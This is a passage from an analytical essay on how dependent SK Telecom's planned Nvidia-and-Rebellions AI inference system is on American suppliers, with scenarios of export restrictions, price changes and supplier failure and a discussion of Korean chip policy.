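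### Four events that would test the claim

Suppose that in 2029 SK Telecom has a working system with GPU racks and R200 racks, and the United States restricts exports of AI hardware to Korea. Nothing suggests that such an order is coming, and Korea is a US ally, but allies have already lost access to American AI once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning. At the November event, reporters asked Nvidia whether pressure from the US Congress on its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could affect GPU deliveries to Korea, and the company did not answer, according to The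 Korea Times.

An order restricting hardware would affect SK Telecom much more slowly than one restricting models. The installed racks would keep running A.X K2, but SK Telecom could not buy more GPUs, bridge chiplets or switches, or replace broken ones. If 5% of the processors failed each year (a rate invented for illustration), 86% would still work after three years. Domestic control would give SK Telecom several years to adapt, which the users of Anthropic's models did not get. Freedom to change suppliers would help less, because AMD is also American.

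SK Telecom would also have its Rebel100 servers, which contain no Nvidia GPUs or NVLink parts. The number of chips per server is undisclosed, but with eight, each server would have 1,152 GB of memory, enough for A.X K2 in 8-bit form and the caches of about 340 conversations of 32,000 tokens each. The 40 servers on order could then hold about 13,500 conversations at once. That could sustain an emergency service for hospitals or ministries, but not a free assistant for the whole country. SK Telecom could add more servers only if the American order did not cover Samsung's factories or the servers' CPUs.

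If Nvidia instead raised its prices or changed its license, everything SK Telecom had already installed should keep running, unless the undisclosed contract allows Nvidia to withdraw rights to software in use. The change would affect SK Telecom's next order. In the earlier cost example, servers account for 50 billion of the 70 billion won per megawatt, and prefill accounts for 60% of the server cost. A 20% rise in GPU prices would then make a million tokens 7.7% more expensive in the mixed system and 12.8% more expensive in a GPU-only one. The R200 would therefore reduce SK Telecom's exposure to GPU prices by 40%. However, Nvidia could also charge more for the bridge chiplets and switches. SK Telecom could buy GPUs from AMD instead, but Rebellions has no other supplier of NVLink parts.

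In January 2026 Sung Nak-ho of Naver Cloud warned that a country that relied on foreign AI could face sudden price increases, according to ZDNet Korea's *"소버린 AI 늦으면 도태된다…기술·데이터·인프라 통제권 갖춰야"* (2026). He was speaking about AI in general, but the warning applies equally to a part with a single supplier.

A new NVLink generation that no longer works with the R200 would do the least immediate harm. The old racks don't need the new switches, and newer GPUs in separate racks could still send caches to the old ones. But Rebellions could sell more R200 racks only while Nvidia kept making the older parts. After that, it would need a new bridge and package. SK Telecom could protect itself by buying spare switches early. If the partners instead put GPUs and R200s on the same NVLink switches, the change would do more harm, because SK Telecom could not upgrade one kind of chip without the other.

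If Rebellions fails to deliver, users may not notice. SK Telecom could fill the empty rack positions with Nvidia's GPUs, which already run A.X K2, and keep the model, the data and the operation under Korean control. By the second meaning, the system would still be mostly sovereign without any Korean AI processors. But Korea would lose its own source of chips, and with it some protection against the first two events. At the planned scale, the system depends more on its American supplier than on its Korean one, because Rebellions is much easier to replace than Nvidia.

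### Does a second partner make Korean chips independent?

The science ministry argues that the agreements with AMD and Nvidia together let Korean NPUs run in many kinds of AI infrastructure without being tied to a particular company or platform, according to HeadTopics. This is a fair claim for the industry as a whole, since FuriosaAI is working with AMD and Rebellions with Nvidia, so a failure on one side would not end the effort. Kim Han-joon, FuriosaAI's chief technology officer, gave an economic reason in August, saying that a customer that depends on one vendor can lose its choices on price and supply, 서 reports.

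The claim is weaker for an individual chip. The Rebel100 and FuriosaAI's RNGD, both sold on PCIe cards, already had this freedom before either agreement. With NVLink, the R200 would be tied more closely to one platform than its predecessor. AMD's agreement does not change that, because an R200 with Nvidia's bridge would not connect to AMD's scale-up network.

Two partners from one country also share a risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each partnership has a 30% chance of failing for reasons of its own, and that there is a 5% chance of an American restriction that stops both. With one partner, the chance of ending up with nothing is

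1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 33.5%.

With two it is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 ≈ 13.6%.

The second partner removes more than half of the risk, which justifies the ministry's policy. But the American restriction accounts for over a third of the remaining risk, and adding another American partner would not reduce that portion.

### What Nvidia gains

Kan and colleagues argue that Nvidia needs customers like Korea. Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a growing share of new computing capacity, and Nvidia could end up with only two important customers, or seven counting the largest cloud companies. All but one of those seven are trying to develop their own chips. Countries that want their own AI infrastructure are an attractive alternative, and most have no chip industry that could replace Nvidia's GPUs.

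Korea makes its own NPUs, which gives Nvidia a reason to bring them onto its platform. At the signing, Nvidia's Raymond Teh described the company's ecosystem as vertically integrated and horizontally open, 이 reports. Other companies can join at certain points, but Nvidia keeps the parts that connect the system.

Nvidia also wants Korean memory. Kan and colleagues estimate that its alliance with SK Group has probably secured it favorable HBM prices and large volumes for 2027. Long contracts like this make the dependence mutual, but they also reduce Korea's leverage in a dispute, because the suppliers have already committed their memory.

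Park Jin-ho, a professor at Dongguk University, likewise sees the alliance as two-sided, since Nvidia's existing markets are reaching their limits. He adds that Huang creates and manages competition among his Korean partners, according to Asia Business Daily's *Growing Challenges Amid Strengthening NVIDIA Alliance*. Rebellions' position is especially delicate because Nvidia sells its own inference chip, the Groq LPU. Shin Dong-ju, head of the Korean NPU maker Mobilint, expected the LPU to make the data-center market brutally competitive. Kim Jong-ki, an executive at the chip-design company Semifive, considered it proof that specialized inference chips have a real market, as ZDNet Korea's *AI 추론칩 꺼낸 엔비디아...韓 NPU, 위기인가 기회인가* (2026) reports.

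Nvidia may have wanted more than a partnership. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was in early talks with Rebellions about a technical agreement, an investment or an acquisition, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Eyes Rebellions Deal as AI Inference Competition Heats Up* (2026). Rebellions confirmed to MoneyToday that Huang and Park Sung-hyun had met but did not disclose what they discussed. The November memorandum may be the outcome of those talks or only a first step.

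An acquisition would move the design of the R200 from Korean to American control and make the third premise of Park's argument false. As an investor, the government would have at least informal influence over the sale. Rebellions has received 300 billion won of public policy money, according to 이 in *'K-반도체' 대표주자 리벨리온, 엔비디아와 손잡나…박성현 대표·젠슨 황 회동*. If all of it went into shares at the March valuation of 3.4 trillion won, it bought about 9% of the company, too little to block a sale by votes alone.

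### The second track

Park Jin-ho wants Korea to work with Nvidia for now while investing in its own technology. Kim reports that Yoon Seok-bin, a professor at Sogang University, calls for the same strategy and warns against giving up technological leadership. Both were discussing Nvidia's wider expansion in Korea in June 2026, five months before the memorandum. The November plan includes a Korean chip in the work with Nvidia. The second part of the strategy would require Korean chips that can serve large customers without Nvidia's parts.

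The government already has a policy for this, called the "K-Nvidia" project. In March 2026 it promised 50 trillion won of long-term capital for AI and chips over five years, including 10 trillion in 2026, and set a goal of five Korean AI-chip "unicorns" by 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *SKT 데이터센터 찾아간 정부...국산 AI반도체 활용 점검* (2026). Rebellions and FuriosaAI already qualify as unicorns, which are private companies worth at least $1 billion. The 50 trillion won is a large sum for startups, but SK Telecom's planned 2-gigawatt AI cloud with Nvidia would cost almost three times as much, at the company's own estimate of 70 trillion won per gigawatt.

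Development funding also does not create customers. Kan and colleagues judge Rebellions and FuriosaAI to be behind Nvidia and AMD in deployment scale, software maturity and commercial availability. 권 reports that at the parliamentary forum in September, Park Sung-hyun asked the government to stop writing public tenders around the specifications of particular foreign GPUs, and instead to ask for "AI accelerators" and compare their measured performance. Rebellions would benefit directly, but the proposal is sensible because a tender that names one company's product rules out alternatives before anyone has tested them.

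The government plans its own test, in which it will run civil servants' AI assistants on Korean NPUs and compare the chips' performance and cost with those of its existing GPUs, according to *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도* (한, 2026). Kim Ji-hoon, a professor at Hanyang University, says buyers care less about a chip's specifications than about the cost of moving a model to it from GPUs (ZDNet Korea, *K-AI칩, 시스템 실증 단계 진입…생태계 전반 자생력 키워야*, 2026). If the government also measures that cost, Korea will have a first public estimate of the cost of leaving Nvidia, at least for office work.
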